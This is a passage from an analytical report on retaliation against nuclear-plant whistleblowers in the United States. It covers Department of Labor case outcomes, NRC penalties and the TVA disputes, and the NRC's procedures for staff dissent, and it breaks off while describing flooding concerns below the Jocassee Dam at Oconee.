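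Fear may have kept employees from taking the next step, either insisting that the reports were related or taking them to the NRC. Employees lacked confidence in the concerns program, and some of those who contacted the NRC after the discovery may have held back earlier. But the discovery and the long shutdown also gave workers new reasons to complain.

The company replaced the reactor lid and many of its managers, and during the shutdown it surveyed employees about their willingness to raise concerns. When the NRC allowed the plant to restart in March 2004, it ordered annual outside assessments of the plant's safety culture for five years, including whether workers felt free to speak up. The guidance that the NRC issued to the rest of the industry in August 2005 did not require any assessments.

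## How retaliation cases end at the Department of Labor

Most workers who file a complaint under Section 211 do not win a ruling. From October 2004 to September 2023, OSHA investigators decided 766 nuclear complaints and found merit in 17, about 2 percent. Another 167 ended in settlements. The department does not publish the value of those settlements, so it is hard to tell how many workers recovered close to what they had lost.

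### The cases of the mid-1990s

In March 1997 GAO published an analysis of nuclear cases that the department had closed between October 1993 and June 1996. GAO examined the first investigation, the judge's recommendation and the Secretary of Labor's final decision separately.

| Stage | Cases | Settled | Average time | Share within the limit the NRC proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First investigation | 164 | 22 (13%) | 128 days | 62% within 120 days |
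| Judge | 118 | 49 (42%) | 271 days | 56% within 240 days |
| Secretary of Labor | 217 | 74 (34%) | 3.3 years in fiscal 1994, 1.3 years in fiscal 1996 | 27% within 90 days |

Department of Labor investigators met the legal 30-day limit in only 16 percent of cases, so the NRC was drafting longer limits that it thought the department could meet.

The three rows cover different sets of cases. The department kept separate databases whose case numbers did not match, so nobody could work out how long a complaint took from start to finish or how many workers lost at the first stage and won later.

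The worst delays came at the last stage, when cases awaited the Secretary of Labor's decision. In 1993 the department's Inspector General called the office that prepared these decisions a "burial ground" for cases. The 26 oldest had waited there for an average of 7.5 years. In *DeCresci v. Lukens Steel Co.*, a 1987 complaint listed in the Department of Labor's *Whistleblower Decisions*, the judge ruled in June 1990, but the Secretary did not rule until December 1993. The department had cleared the backlog by the end of 1996, when an average case spent about four months at this stage.

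The delays also protected some employers from fines. The NRC has five years to penalise a violation, and until 1993 it usually waited for the Secretary's decision before acting. In some cases the five years ran out before the Secretary ruled.

A second report, GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (September 1997), included the department's count of cases decided on their merits. There were 51 from January 1994 to March 1997. Judges recommended ruling for the employer in 44 and for the worker in seven. The Secretary or the Administrative Review Board then reversed 11 of the recommendations for employers and one of those for workers, so workers won 17 of the 51 cases, or one in three. The department approved 95 settlements in the same period.

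### OSHA's figures since 2005

The totals below combine OSHA's yearly figures for Section 211. The figures come from the tables *Cases Received* for fiscal years 2005 to 2007 and *Whistleblower Docketed Cases Received* for 2008 to 2018, and from later OSHA statistics up to 2023.

| Outcome at OSHA, fiscal years 2005–2023 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 463 | 60% |
| Settled | 167 | 22% |
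| Withdrawn by the worker | 96 | 13% |
| Moved to a federal court | 23 | 3% |
| Found to have merit | 17 | 2% |
| Total | 766 | 100% |

OSHA counts each worker separately, so a case with three complainants adds three to the total. A worker whose complaint OSHA dismissed could still have won before a judge, but the tables do not include decisions by judges or courts.

All 17 findings of merit date from 2019 or earlier. In the next four years OSHA decided 71 nuclear complaints without finding merit in any. The number of nuclear complaints it received also fell, from 64 in fiscal year 2013 to nine in 2022 and 13 in 2023. Complaints under all the laws that OSHA enforces rose slightly over that decade, from 2,968 to 3,243, so the fall was not part of a general trend. Nuclear employers may have treated workers better, or workers may have given up on the process. As of May 2026, the latest figures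 on OSHA's site were for 2023.

### Why settlements blur the win rate

OSHA counts every settlement as a positive outcome for the worker. By that measure, workers succeeded in 184 of 766 complaints, or 24 percent. If only findings of merit count, they succeeded in 17, or 2 percent. Those 17 are just under 4 percent of the 480 complaints that ended in either a dismissal or a finding of merit.

These percentages don't measure the share of workers who suffered retaliation. An employer may settle because it expects to lose, or because fighting a weak claim would cost more than settling it. OSHA's tables also count settlements the same way whether the worker received three years' pay or a neutral reference and a few thousand dollars.

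Settlements also change the mix of cases that judges see. If 40 of 100 complaints are sound and employers settle 30 of those, judges hear the remaining 70, of which only ten are sound. Even if judges decide every case correctly, workers will win 14 percent of them, although 40 percent of the original complaints were sound. If employers mostly settle weak claims instead, the win rate will overstate the share of complaints that were sound.

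Evidence from other whistleblower laws suggests that many settlements are small. The department's Inspector General audited complaints under three of these laws and found that settlements, which made up 21 percent of outcomes, were "generally minimal" (*Complainants Did Not Always Receive Appropriate Investigations Under the Whistleblower Protection Program*, 2010). The outcome data also contain errors. GAO reported in 2009 that workers had a favourable outcome in 21 percent of complaints closed in fiscal year 2007 under all of OSHA's whistleblower laws, but after checking the settlement agreements it said the true figure might be about 19 percent.

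### James Speegle's ten years

James Speegle was a painter and foreman for Stone & Webster, a contractor helping the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) restart the first reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama. His crew painted the inside of the doughnut-shaped water tank beneath the reactor. In an accident, loose paint could clog the pumps that supply emergency cooling water.

In spring 2004 managers planned to let apprentices do some of this work. Speegle and other experienced painters objected, partly over safety and partly because they feared losing jobs. When managers announced in May that the plan would go ahead, Speegle told the general foreman in front of the crew that they could "shove it". The company suspended him and then fired him for insubordination. According to EHS Today's *Department of Labor*, the firing came two days after he took his concern to the NRC.

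His complaint then went back and forth for a decade:

- **2006:** After a week-long trial the year before, a judge ruled that Speegle had not shown that his safety concerns contributed to the firing.
- **September 2009:** The Administrative Review Board reversed the judge and found retaliation.
- **2012:** The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back to the department.
- **2013:** A second judge ruled that the company would have fired Speegle anyway.
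- **April 2014:** The Board told that judge to reconsider, because he had not discussed some important facts.
- **July 2014:** The judge reached the same result.
- **15 December 2014:** The Board dismissed the complaint.

Much of the dispute was about who should judge the facts. The Board must normally accept a judge's findings of fact, but the Eleventh Circuit noted in its opinion, published by Leagle, that the Board had contradicted the judge by finding that the company gave "pretextual, shifting explanations".

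That rule also decided the last stage of the case. According to the summary in the Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board* (2014), the majority did not think the company had a strong case. But it thought the company had met the "clear and convincing" standard, because the judge had found that managers tolerated Speegle's earlier complaints and acted only after the outburst, which was about jobs and not safety.

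Speegle got neither reinstatement nor back pay from the complaint, though his criticism of the paint seems to have been right. TVA later made Stone & Webster redo the work at the company's own expense, according to his lawyers' press release, Business Wire's *Nuclear Whistleblower Receives Favorable Ruling from Department of Labor*. The department had to decide only why the company had fired him, not whether the coating was sound.

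### A worker who won

In *Dias-Robainas v. Florida Power & Light*, the company ordered an employee to take a psychological examination to prove fitness for duty, and fired the employee for refusing. The judge recommended dismissing the complaint in October 1993. In January 1996 the Secretary of Labor reversed that recommendation and ordered the company to reinstate the employee with back pay and interest, and to pay legal fees and other costs.

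The company asked the Secretary to reconsider and lost in April. The case went back to a judge to decide the full remedy, but the two sides settled, and the Board approved the settlement on 4 November 1996. The Department of Labor's *Whistleblower Decisions* gives these dates but not the amount the company paid. A settlement can replace reinstatement with money, so a worker who clearly won the case may not have returned to the plant.

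The sums are public in some older cases, such as Joseph Macktal's, in which the lawyers received more than he did.

### What a winning worker can collect

Back pay covers the wages a worker lost, minus what the worker earned elsewhere. For example, suppose an electrician who earned $90,000 a year spent three years away from the plant and made $120,000 in other jobs during that time. The lost wages are $270,000, so the employer owes $150,000 plus interest. An electrician who found an equally good job within a month would receive very little back pay, even if the retaliation was blatant.

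Employers often argue that the worker should have looked harder for another job. In *Douglas v. SkyWest Airlines* (2009), an aviation case, the Board, which also hears nuclear cases, held that the employer must prove that comparable jobs were available and that the worker did not make a reasonable effort to find one.

Legal fees are a bigger obstacle than they appear from the statute. The employer pays them only if the worker wins, so the worker or the lawyer must cover them until then. The wait may continue even after a win. The department's list *Energy Reorganization Act 2002 and 2003-ERA* includes a 2002 complaint in which the Board was still issuing orders on fees in August 2010.

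Workers told GAO that this burden was one of the system's main faults. The NRC's 1994 review team wanted the Department of Labor to defend its own findings of retaliation when an employer appealed, so that workers would not have to defend them alone. The department said in 1996 that it would like this power but would use it "selectively and cautiously" because of the expense.

Reinstatement would reassure other workers more than any other remedy, since they would see a colleague return, but it is also the hardest to carry out. In the mid-1990s, a case took about 2.5 years on average from the day a judge received it to the final ruling. By the time a case ends, the employer has usually filled or abolished the job. For contractors' workers, the project itself may also be over. The Browns Ferry restart, for example, was finished long before Speegle's case ended.

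A worker who returns may answer to the same managers and work beside colleagues who resent the complaint. Officials at one company told GAO that after a maintenance worker made public allegations, they gave him a comfortable desk job to avoid further charges of retaliation. They said his co-workers were unhappy about it. If returning is impractical, a judge can award front pay, which is money for future wages.

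### The industry's case against the system

For its September 1997 report, GAO interviewed officials from 15 companies with 52 of the country's 110 reactors. The officials supported the law's purpose, but none who had recently defended a case was satisfied with the process. The September report included no interviews with workers who had made allegations. GAO had interviewed ten such workers for its March report, along with lawyers for both sides, and their answers often contradict the companies' account.

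Companies complained about duplicate investigations. After a single firing, OSHA could investigate, a judge could then disregard OSHA's results and start again, and the NRC could open its own investigation, even after the worker had settled. The companies wanted the NRC to wait until the Department of Labor had finished. Workers complained that the NRC had left retaliation to the Department of Labor for too long.

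The Board's chair agreed that it might be worth reviewing whether the first investigation was useful. NRC staff replied that the investigation led to many settlements and that they would have more work without it. The companies had a fair point about the cost of questioning the same managers two or three times, but a fresh hearing is the only chance for a worker whose complaint OSHA has investigated badly.

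Managers also said that employees used complaints to block ordinary discipline. They described "insurance policy" writers, who raised a safety issue when they expected a poor appraisal or a layoff, and "entrepreneurs", who wanted a payoff. They said some contract workers threatened to complain so that a company would keep them on after a refuelling shutdown. As a result, supervisors consulted lawyers and personnel staff before taking routine action, even when they doubted that an employee was fit for duty.

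Neither the companies nor the Nuclear Energy Institute, their trade association, had figures on such abuse, and the institute doubted that anyone could collect them. NRC investigators found no discrimination in 96 of the 106 cases they closed in fiscal year 1996, which gives the managers some support. But a complaint can be honest even if investigators find no retaliation. Complaints do rise before layoffs, as managers said, but they would also rise if companies used layoffs to get rid of people who had spoken up.

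The NRC answered that a worker's motive does not affect whether a safety concern is true. Its officials conceded that most concerns were not "show stoppers", but feared that workers whose small concerns went unanswered would not report large ones.

Several of the Secretary's rulings alarmed the companies, which said the *Dias-Robainas* decision would make managers afraid to order psychological examinations. In *Mosbaugh v. Georgia Power*, the Secretary protected an employee who had secretly taped colleagues and managers to support his reports to the NRC. The companies thought this ruling would stop people from talking frankly about safety. In *Saporito v. Florida Power and Light*, the Secretary held that a worker could take a concern to the NRC without telling plant management. The Board's officials replied that these rulings followed precedents under similar laws. Its chair added that a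 worker must still prove that the protected act caused the punishment.

Companies also thought the Secretary overruled judges too often. They first counted 19 reversals in 38 cases for 1995 and later counted 14 in 42, while the department counted seven in 24. Some judges agreed with the companies that a person who has watched the witnesses can best decide whom to believe. GAO found no reversal in which the documents gave a witness's credibility as the main reason.

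Workers pursuing retaliation claims described years of legal bills, in some cases while earning no wage. The companies' weakest argument was therefore that a worker who complains takes no financial risk, though that may be true of a confidential report to the NRC. Both sides wanted faster decisions, and settlement judges, who try to broker an agreement before a full hearing, seemed to help. From July 1996 to July 1997 the department referred ten nuclear cases to these judges, and nine settled.

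### Why most complaints fail

Some complaints fail because they are weak. The worker may have reported nothing that the law protects, or the employer may have had a good reason for firing the worker. Judges favoured the employer in 44 of the 51 cases from the mid-1990s. Their rulings are better evidence of weak claims than dismissals by OSHA, because judges hear witnesses under cross-examination and let each side demand the other's documents, but the rulings cover only cases that were not settled. However, the Secretary and the Board disagreed with the judges in a quarter of those 44 cases.

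Other complaints fail for lack of evidence. The employer holds the appraisals, e-mails and layoff lists, and at OSHA the worker depends on the investigator to obtain them. The Inspector General's 2010 audit found that investigators did not always do this properly. The audit did not cover nuclear cases, but OSHA investigates those too.

The record under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the corporate fraud law, makes it less likely that the nuclear industry itself explains the low success rate. From fiscal year 2005 to 2023, OSHA's tables show 3,459 decisions under that law:

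- 60 percent were dismissals, the same share as under Section 211;
- 18 percent were settlements, slightly fewer;
- 7 percent were cases moved to court, more than twice the nuclear share; and
- 1 percent were findings of merit.

The same investigators handle cases under both laws and apply the same burdens of proof. Under either law, workers must connect a punishment to a report when only the manager knows the real reason. But the comparison is loose, because many people who report fraud are accountants or executives, who may be better able to afford a lawsuit, and no resident inspectors work at their offices. Similar percentages could also result from different mixtures of weak claims and poor investigations.

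Delay affects which workers can afford to continue, whatever the merits of their claims. OSHA does not publish why workers withdrew 96 nuclear complaints, but some may have run out of money. Four consecutive cases from 2015 in a Department of Labor list show how long a worker can wait for a decision. Two workers, one of them at Palisades, settled in early 2016. A third dropped the case that July. The fourth, who had complained about TVA, waited until May 2018 for a judge's decision and lost.

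The department is not responsible for all of the delay. Its chief judge told GAO in 1997 that few workers or employers were ready for an early hearing and that requests for more time were normal. In 2009 GAO also blamed rising caseloads and more complicated cases.

OSHA's whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025, while the complaints it opened rose to 3,352, according to *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, an analysis by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers. That is about 29 new complaints per employee, up from 22. The department's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027 would move 38 of the 114 employees to a new Office of Civil Rights, which would take over all complaints except those under the general workplace safety law. The new office would be the third to investigate Section 211 cases since 1978.

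## NRC penalties for retaliation and the Tennessee Valley Authority

The NRC can punish an employer for retaliation whether or not the worker wins at the Department of Labor, but it seldom does. Most complaints end before anyone investigates them. An employer can contest a proposed fine, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) has done so with some success.

### From allegation to penalty

If an inspector reports a bad weld, is laid off and complains to the NRC, the agency's staff first decide whether the facts make a prima facie showing of retaliation, using the same four points as OSHA. The NRC reported that 41 percent of retaliation concerns about reactors met this test in 2024, up from 39 percent in 2023.

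If the inspector's claim passes, the NRC may offer mediation before it investigates. A neutral mediator helps the inspector and the employer seek a settlement, and either side can withdraw. If they settle, the NRC does not investigate or penalise the alleged retaliation. The agency made 18 offers in 2024, and eight led to an agreement to mediate. By mid-April 2025, only one case mediated in 2024 had settled, and it began with an allegation from an earlier year. Two others were still open. In the past, about half of mediated cases ended in a settlement.

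Otherwise the case goes to the NRC's Office of Investigations, where an investigation can take up to a year. By 30 April 2025, most of the 2024 concerns that warranted investigation were still open, and the NRC had substantiated none. Of the claims that had met the prima facie test, 26 percent were closed. In 83 percent of those closed cases, or about one in five of all the claims that met the test, the worker had turned down mediation or an investigation and withdrawn the claim.

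The NRC's Office of Investigations opened 23 retaliation investigations in fiscal year 2025, about twice as many as in 2021, and closed 25. The *Office of Investigations Annual Report* doesn't give the number of cases in which investigators found retaliation. None of the five investigations it describes as significant was a retaliation case.

NRC lawyers and enforcement staff review the investigators' evidence and can reject their finding. If they accept it, the employer may reply in writing, argue its case at a conference or ask for mediation with the NRC. The NRC may then issue a notice of violation and propose a fine. An employer that refuses to pay can demand a hearing before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. There, NRC staff argue the case in the worker's place, under the same burdens of proof as at the Department of Labor. The NRC's commissioners hear appeals.

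The fine depends largely on the rank of the manager involved. Wilson (2021) explained in *TVA*, a letter from the NRC's head of enforcement, that the NRC normally places a case involving a corporate executive at the second-highest of four severity levels, with a base fine of $240,000. The NRC doubles this if the company deserves no credit for finding and correcting the problem. But federal rules at the time capped the fine for a one-day violation at $303,471, so the doubling added only about $63,000.

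Reactor owners have recently faced few fines of any kind. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 lists 14 proposed fines totaling $188,000. The NRC proposed 12 in 2025, totaling $203,400, with none against a reactor licensee, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). These totals cover every type of violation, so no reactor licensee faced a proposed fine for retaliation in 2025.

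### 687 complaints and no findings

The Better Government Association, an Illinois watchdog group that does investigative reporting, counted 687 retaliation complaints by nuclear plant workers to the NRC from 2010 to 2016. The NRC investigated about a third of them and upheld none, according to the group's *Nobody Really Cares*.

Marilyn Lingle measured radiation on scrap metal at the closed Zion plant in Illinois, which the contractor ZionSolutions was dismantling. Her careful pace frustrated colleagues, and managers reprimanded and suspended her. She complained to the NRC, which opened an investigation. Two months later she died in what the coroner ruled an accident. A year after her death, the investigators concluded that managers had "greatly exaggerated" their accusations and that her complaint was valid. The NRC rejected those findings after a final review with its lawyers and took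 no action against the company.

In another case, the Department of Labor and the NRC disagreed. Chris Mikusko, a security worker at Palisades for 28 years, lost his job in 2013 after reporting security problems. The Department of Labor ordered the plant's owner at the time, Entergy, to reinstate him, and he then settled and did not return. The NRC found his claim unsubstantiated. It later surveyed the plant's workers, and everyone who replied from the security department said they were not comfortable raising issues without fear of retaliation. The survey shows that an unsubstantiated claim can come from a department with a serious problem, though it doesn't prove why Entergy dismissed Mikusko.

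An NRC spokeswoman, Prema Chandrathil, said the agency has a "very low" threshold for accepting an allegation and needs far more evidence to find a company at fault. She added that more than a quarter of the complaints were never investigated because the worker and the company had settled. Both points are fair objections to measuring upheld findings against all 687 complaints, but they do not explain why some 230 investigations produced no finding that the NRC upheld.

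The NRC had upheld complaints in other years. Its Inspector General reported in 1993 that the agency had investigated 44 of 609 complaints over about five years, and that seven had led to enforcement action. In fiscal year 1996, investigators substantiated ten cases, 9 percent of those they completed. Callan (1997) reported in *Re-evaluation of SECY-96-199 Issues* that those ten had led to eight enforcement actions and $340,000 in fines by the following July. At the fiscal 1996 rate, investigators would have substantiated about 20 cases from 2010 to 2016, so it is unlikely that no complaints were upheld in that period by chance.

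Mediation may account for part of the change. The NRC began offering it in 2004, and if companies settle the complaints they expect to lose, investigators are left with weaker ones. Mediation with the NRC can also hide a finding, because a case may end in an agreed order with no formal violation. The legal review may also have become harder to pass, as the ZionSolutions case suggests. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

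Billie Garde, a lawyer who has represented nuclear workers for more than three decades, told the Better Government Association that workers often accept back pay in return for leaving or staying silent about their concerns. NRC rules forbid settlements that stop workers from reporting hazards, and the agency must still examine the hazard. But Garde argued that the NRC takes concerns less seriously once nobody is pressing them.

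### TVA and the interviews at Watts Bar

TVA is a federal corporation that supplies electricity to Tennessee and parts of neighbouring states. It has seven reactors, at Browns Ferry in Alabama and at Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee. It also has a long history of disputes over retaliation.

In 1985 TVA hired an outside firm, Quality Technology Company, to interview workers at Watts Bar, which was still under construction, and the workers raised thousands of concerns. That year TVA also shut down all five of its operating reactors, at Sequoyah and Browns Ferry, mainly for reasons other than the interviews. At Sequoyah, for example, TVA could not show that electrical equipment would work under accident conditions. Sequoyah returned to service in 1988, and the first reactor at Watts Bar did not start until 1996. The first reactor at Browns Ferry was still being prepared for restart when James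 Speegle lost his job there in 2004.

In the interviews, as in the survey that GAO later recommended to the NRC, an outsider asked workers directly instead of waiting for them to come forward. Some of the concerns were probably minor or already known, but there were so many that TVA's ordinary channels seem to have been missing or failing to resolve a large number of them.

### Gary Fiser's case

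TVA successfully fought an early NRC fine. The NRC proposed the fine after the Secretary of Labor found that TVA had refused to rehire a former employee with a history of raising safety concerns. In January 1998 a federal appeals court reversed the Secretary's finding, which removed the basis for the fine, according to the NRC.

The next dispute concerned Gary Fiser, a chemistry specialist who had filed two retaliation complaints with the Department of Labor. He and two colleagues had also written to a U.S. senator about the treatment of TVA workers who raised safety issues. In July 1996, during a large reorganisation, TVA chose somebody else as chemistry program manager at Sequoyah. NRC (2000) announced a proposed fine of $110,000 and notices of violation to two managers.

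TVA said it had acted for business reasons. After a 25-day hearing, the licensing board ruled two to one in 2003 that retaliation had played some part in the decision, but it cut the fine to $44,000. The majority thought that TVA's doubts about Fiser's performance had also played a large part, and that the company had no fair warning in 1996 that acting on any retaliatory motive, however small, would break the rule.

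Both the industry and the NRC's staff had a lot at stake in TVA's appeal because the NRC had never fully litigated a fine for retaliation. TVA wanted the commissioners to apply the tests that courts use in ordinary discrimination cases, which would have made retaliation harder to prove. In their August 2004 decision, the commissioners instead chose the burdens of proof in Section 211. They upheld the board's ruling in part, reversed it in part and sent the case back, leaving the fine unresolved eight years after TVA passed over Fiser.

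In October 2001 the NRC proposed another fine against TVA, this one $88,000 for retaliation against a power maintenance specialist, according to a database kept by Good Jobs First, a research group that tracks corporate penalties.

### The 2009 order and the Watts Bar letter

In 2009 investigators found retaliation in two cases at Browns Ferry. One involved a contractor's senior assessor who, according to NRC (2009), had apparently lost his job in June 2005 at least partly because he had questioned his manager's independence. The other involved a maintenance mechanic who had raised concerns about the plant's fitness-for-duty program, which is meant to keep impaired employees away from nuclear work.

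TVA asked for mediation, and the two sides reached agreement in a single session that December. The NRC issued no notice of violation and no fine. TVA accepted a binding order, the NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2009). The order mainly required TVA to review every proposed dismissal or similar action at its nuclear plants before it took effect, to check that it was lawful and would not frighten other workers. Significant actions by contractors needed a similar review. TVA also had to train new supervisors and commission two independent surveys of its safety culture by the end of 2013.

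The order credited TVA with steps it had already taken, including posters, drop boxes for anonymous concerns and pens printed with the slogan "Speak Up For Safety". Most of these measures were meant to let workers know they could raise concerns. The review of dismissals was more promising because it applied to managers at the moment they might retaliate.

Lochbaum (2017) acknowledged in *Tennessee Valley Authority's Nuclear Safety Culture Déjà vu* that TVA wrote the required procedure, but TVA did not follow it properly at Watts Bar. In March 2016 the NRC sent that plant a chilling effect letter about its operations department. The NRC announced that inspectors returned in the autumn and found that TVA had failed to carry out the reviews as ordered from November 2014 to August 2016. This led to another mediation and, in July 2017, a second order.

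In November 2015, operators at Watts Bar failed to follow procedures during a reactor startup and then failed to record events properly. NRC (2020) announced fines totalling $903,471 for the incident. The fines were not for retaliation, but at the time of the startup TVA was neglecting a safeguard at the plant meant to keep workers willing to object.

### The penalties of 2020

In March 2018 Erin Henderson, TVA's director of corporate nuclear licensing, complained that several employees were trying to intimidate and undermine her. They included Michael McBrearty, who worked in licensing at Sequoyah, and Beth Wetzel, who reported to Henderson. Henderson alleged that McBrearty was targeting her because she had prompted an investigation of his relationship with a colleague. She also suspected that McBrearty and Wetzel had a part in bringing in NRC inspectors.

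A TVA lawyer investigated and upheld the complaint against McBrearty. TVA put him on paid leave for 83 days, until he resigned to take another job. Wetzel, meanwhile, wrote to Henderson's superior, Joseph Shea, that Henderson used TVA's procedures as "punitive and retaliatory tools". TVA's lawyers judged that Wetzel's messages were part of a pattern of harassment and recommended dismissing her. An internal review board approved, and TVA fired her in January 2019.

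The Department of Labor sided with Wetzel and ordered TVA to reinstate her and pay more than $200,000 in back pay, benefits, damages and legal fees, according to Insurance Journal's *Labor Dept Rules Tennessee Utility Illegally Fired Whistleblower* (2020). TVA disagreed with the findings.

The NRC then cited TVA and two senior leaders for discrimination violations in August 2020. *NRC Cites TVA, Two Senior Leaders for Discrimination Violations*, in the law firm newsletter Nuclear Employer Alert, called this the NRC's most significant action on retaliation in recent years, but the NRC later withdrew the entire action.

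| Target | NRC action in 2020 | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Shea, vice president | Immediate five-year ban from NRC-licensed work | Withdrawn on 22 January 2021 |
| Erin Henderson, director | Notice of violation for deliberate misconduct | Withdrawn on 22 January 2021 |
| TVA | Fine of $606,942 for four violations | Withdrawn on 8 November 2021 |

The case against Shea failed first. The NRC's staff argued that TVA's lawyers and its internal review board had merely provided cover for retaliation. A licensing board found no evidence of this and lifted the immediate ban, because Shea could reasonably have relied on the advice of the lawyers and the review board. The commissioners agreed unanimously. The review board existed to catch retaliation before it happened, as the 2009 order had required, and its approval became an important part of an executive's defence.

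The staff then dropped the claim that the misconduct was deliberate, but the fine against TVA stayed the same. Wilson explained that the fine would have exceeded the legal cap even at the lower severity level.

TVA asked another licensing board to dismiss the fine, and in November 2021 the board threw out three of the four violations and part of the fourth. Section 211 forbids discrimination in pay and in the "terms, conditions, or privileges of employment". The board reasoned that neither a colleague's complaint nor an investigation changes any of these. It noted that an employer can hardly know whether a complaint is retaliatory before investigating it. It also held that ordinary paid leave is not a punishment under the law.

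The staff had proposed a broader test of whether the employer's conduct would deter a reasonable worker from speaking up. In the NRC ruling, the board replied that this test belongs to laws with broader wording. The board's reading stays close to the text, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Dismisses Violations of NRC's Anti-Retaliation Regulation* (2021) advised employers that paid leave alone would no longer count as retaliation. But colleagues who see someone sent home for almost three months may well keep quiet, even if that person is still paid.

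The only charge the board left for a hearing was that TVA had dismissed Wetzel partly because of protected activity. The board called the evidence so far "scant" but saw real disputes about whether her criticism of Henderson concerned safety and whether the review board knew she was suspected of contacting the NRC. Five days later the staff withdrew that charge too, in the NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action and Order Imposing Civil Monetary Penalty* (2021). The NRC therefore never decided whether Wetzel's dismissal was retaliation.

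### Could fines of this size deter?

The money alone is unlikely to deter a utility. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour brings in $960,000 a day, so the whole TVA fine equaled about 15 hours of that revenue. TVA also has no shareholders, so its customers would in effect have paid the fine.

The chance of a fine matters as much as its size. Even in fiscal year 1996, a relatively active year, fines totaled $340,000, or roughly $3,200 for each of about 106 completed investigations. From 2021 to 2025, the NRC's proposed fines for all types of violations averaged $311,400 a year, according to Morgan Lewis. A manager who expected an engineer's safety concern to delay a restart by a day would have had little financial reason to fear a fine for silencing the engineer.

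Other consequences may deter retaliation more than fines do. A contested case can take weeks of senior managers' time, and TVA's case involved depositions of about 19 people. A finding of retaliation can also lead to closer inspection, and at Millstone the long shutdown cost far more than the fines. A five-year ban would worry an executive more than a fine on the company. After Shea's case, however, managers may expect a ban to fail if lawyers and a review board have approved their decision.

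Retaliation complaints about TVA's plants remain common. The NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received* lists 88 retaliation allegations from January 2022 to June 2026 that met the prima facie test and concerned operating reactor sites. Fourteen of them, or 16 percent, were about TVA, which has about 7 percent of the country's reactors. TVA's repeated cases do not prove that penalties had no effect, since nobody can count any dismissals they may have deterred.

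## Dissent by the NRC's own staff

NRC engineers can disagree with their employer more easily than most plant workers can. They are federal employees, so they are harder to dismiss than a welder working for a contractor, and the agency has written procedures for hearing their objections. When Robert Pollard objected to the licensing of Indian Point in 1976, he resigned and took his case to CBS. An engineer in his position today could file a formal dissent, keep working and expect a written answer.

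### The routes for dissent

The NRC expects employees to talk to their supervisor first. If that fails, its open door policy lets them take any work-related concern to any manager in the agency.

Non-concurrence applies to documents still in draft. According to the NRC's *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*, an employee who helped write or review a draft can formally refuse to agree to it. Lutz and Cole (2025) explained in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* that managers then summarise the objection in their own words, and the employee confirms that the summary is accurate.

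Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee who disagrees can file a differing professional opinion under a procedure set out in a directive (NRC, 2023). For example, an engineer who thinks the agency was wrong to accept a utility's flood calculation would describe the objection, the likely consequences of ignoring it and an alternative. The engineer may also suggest members for a review panel, which normally has three members, including one from the engineer's list. Panel members should have no authority over the engineer and should ignore the engineer's possible motives.

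| Stage | Who acts | Goal in 2023 (business days) |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Program manager | 10 |
| Attempt at an informal solution | Program manager, engineer and decision-maker | 10 |
| Choice of panel | Program manager, enforcement director, engineer and decision-maker | 10 |
| Report | Panel | 75 |
| Decision | Usually the head of the office that took the original position | 30 |
| Total | | 135 |

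The panel only gives advice, so an office head whose own office is being challenged can reject it. The engineer then has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, who runs the agency's staff. The agency aimed to decide appeals within another 77 business days. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal.

An engineer whose differing professional opinion is rejected must carry out the NRC's decision but can still go to the Inspector General or Congress. The program does not accept anonymous opinions, but a manager may file an opinion for an engineer who wants confidentiality. In a small specialty, colleagues may still guess who wrote it.

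### How often dissent changes a decision

Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that each year staff make thousands of decisions and use the two formal processes about ten times or fewer (*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). He did not say how many of these objections changed a decision.

The public case files may leave out some of the program's successes, so counting them would not show how often it succeeds. The NRC considers publishing a file only if the employee asks, and managers decide what to release. If the two sides reach an informal solution, the employee withdraws the opinion and the file stays internal.

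Former officials told Lutz and Cole that some employees filed dissents only to have the agency record their view in case a similar problem arose later. One former branch chief said many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without differing professional opinions. These accounts are useful, but they come mostly from people who received dissent. The report lists 26 former positions for its participants, including 20 as commissioners or managers and only one as an engineer.

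### Michael Peck and the faults near Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, the California plant whose owner, Pacific Gas & Electric, had found errors in its earthquake calculations in 1981. In 2008 scientists identified another fault, the Shoreline fault, less than a mile from the reactors. The company later estimated that this fault and two others nearby could shake the plant with a peak acceleration of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 times that of gravity.

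The plant's original design standard for its most severe earthquake was 0.4 g. The NRC had made an exception for the larger Hosgri fault, which geologists found offshore during construction, by accepting an analysis at 0.75 g that used less cautious assumptions.

The company and the NRC reasoned that a plant able to withstand 0.75 g from the Hosgri fault could also withstand the weaker shaking from the other faults. Peck replied that the exception covered only the Hosgri fault, so the stricter method still applied to the rest. He argued that the reactors should not run until the company showed that their safety equipment met that test.

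Peck filed a differing professional opinion in 2013, after leaving the plant. The panel disagreed with him, and the executive director rejected his appeal in September 2014. He also wrote to the Senate committee that oversees the NRC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Nuclear Engineer Loses Whistleblower Retaliation Appeal* (2021).

As at Millstone, the NRC could judge a plant safe even if it fell outside the analysis on which its licence rested. Peck received a detailed answer through the program, and the NRC published the file, so outsiders could examine both arguments. But the people who made the final decision worked for the agency whose position he was disputing.

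### The dam above Oconee

Richard Perkins and Lawrence Criscione, two NRC engineers, objected more to the agency's secrecy and slowness than to an official position. They were concerned about flooding at nuclear plants downstream of dams, above all at Oconee in South Carolina. If the Jocassee Dam upstream failed, water could rise well above the five-foot wall around the building that held Oconee's backup shutdown equipment. The three reactors might then lose cooling, much as the reactors at Fukushima did after the 2011 tsunami.

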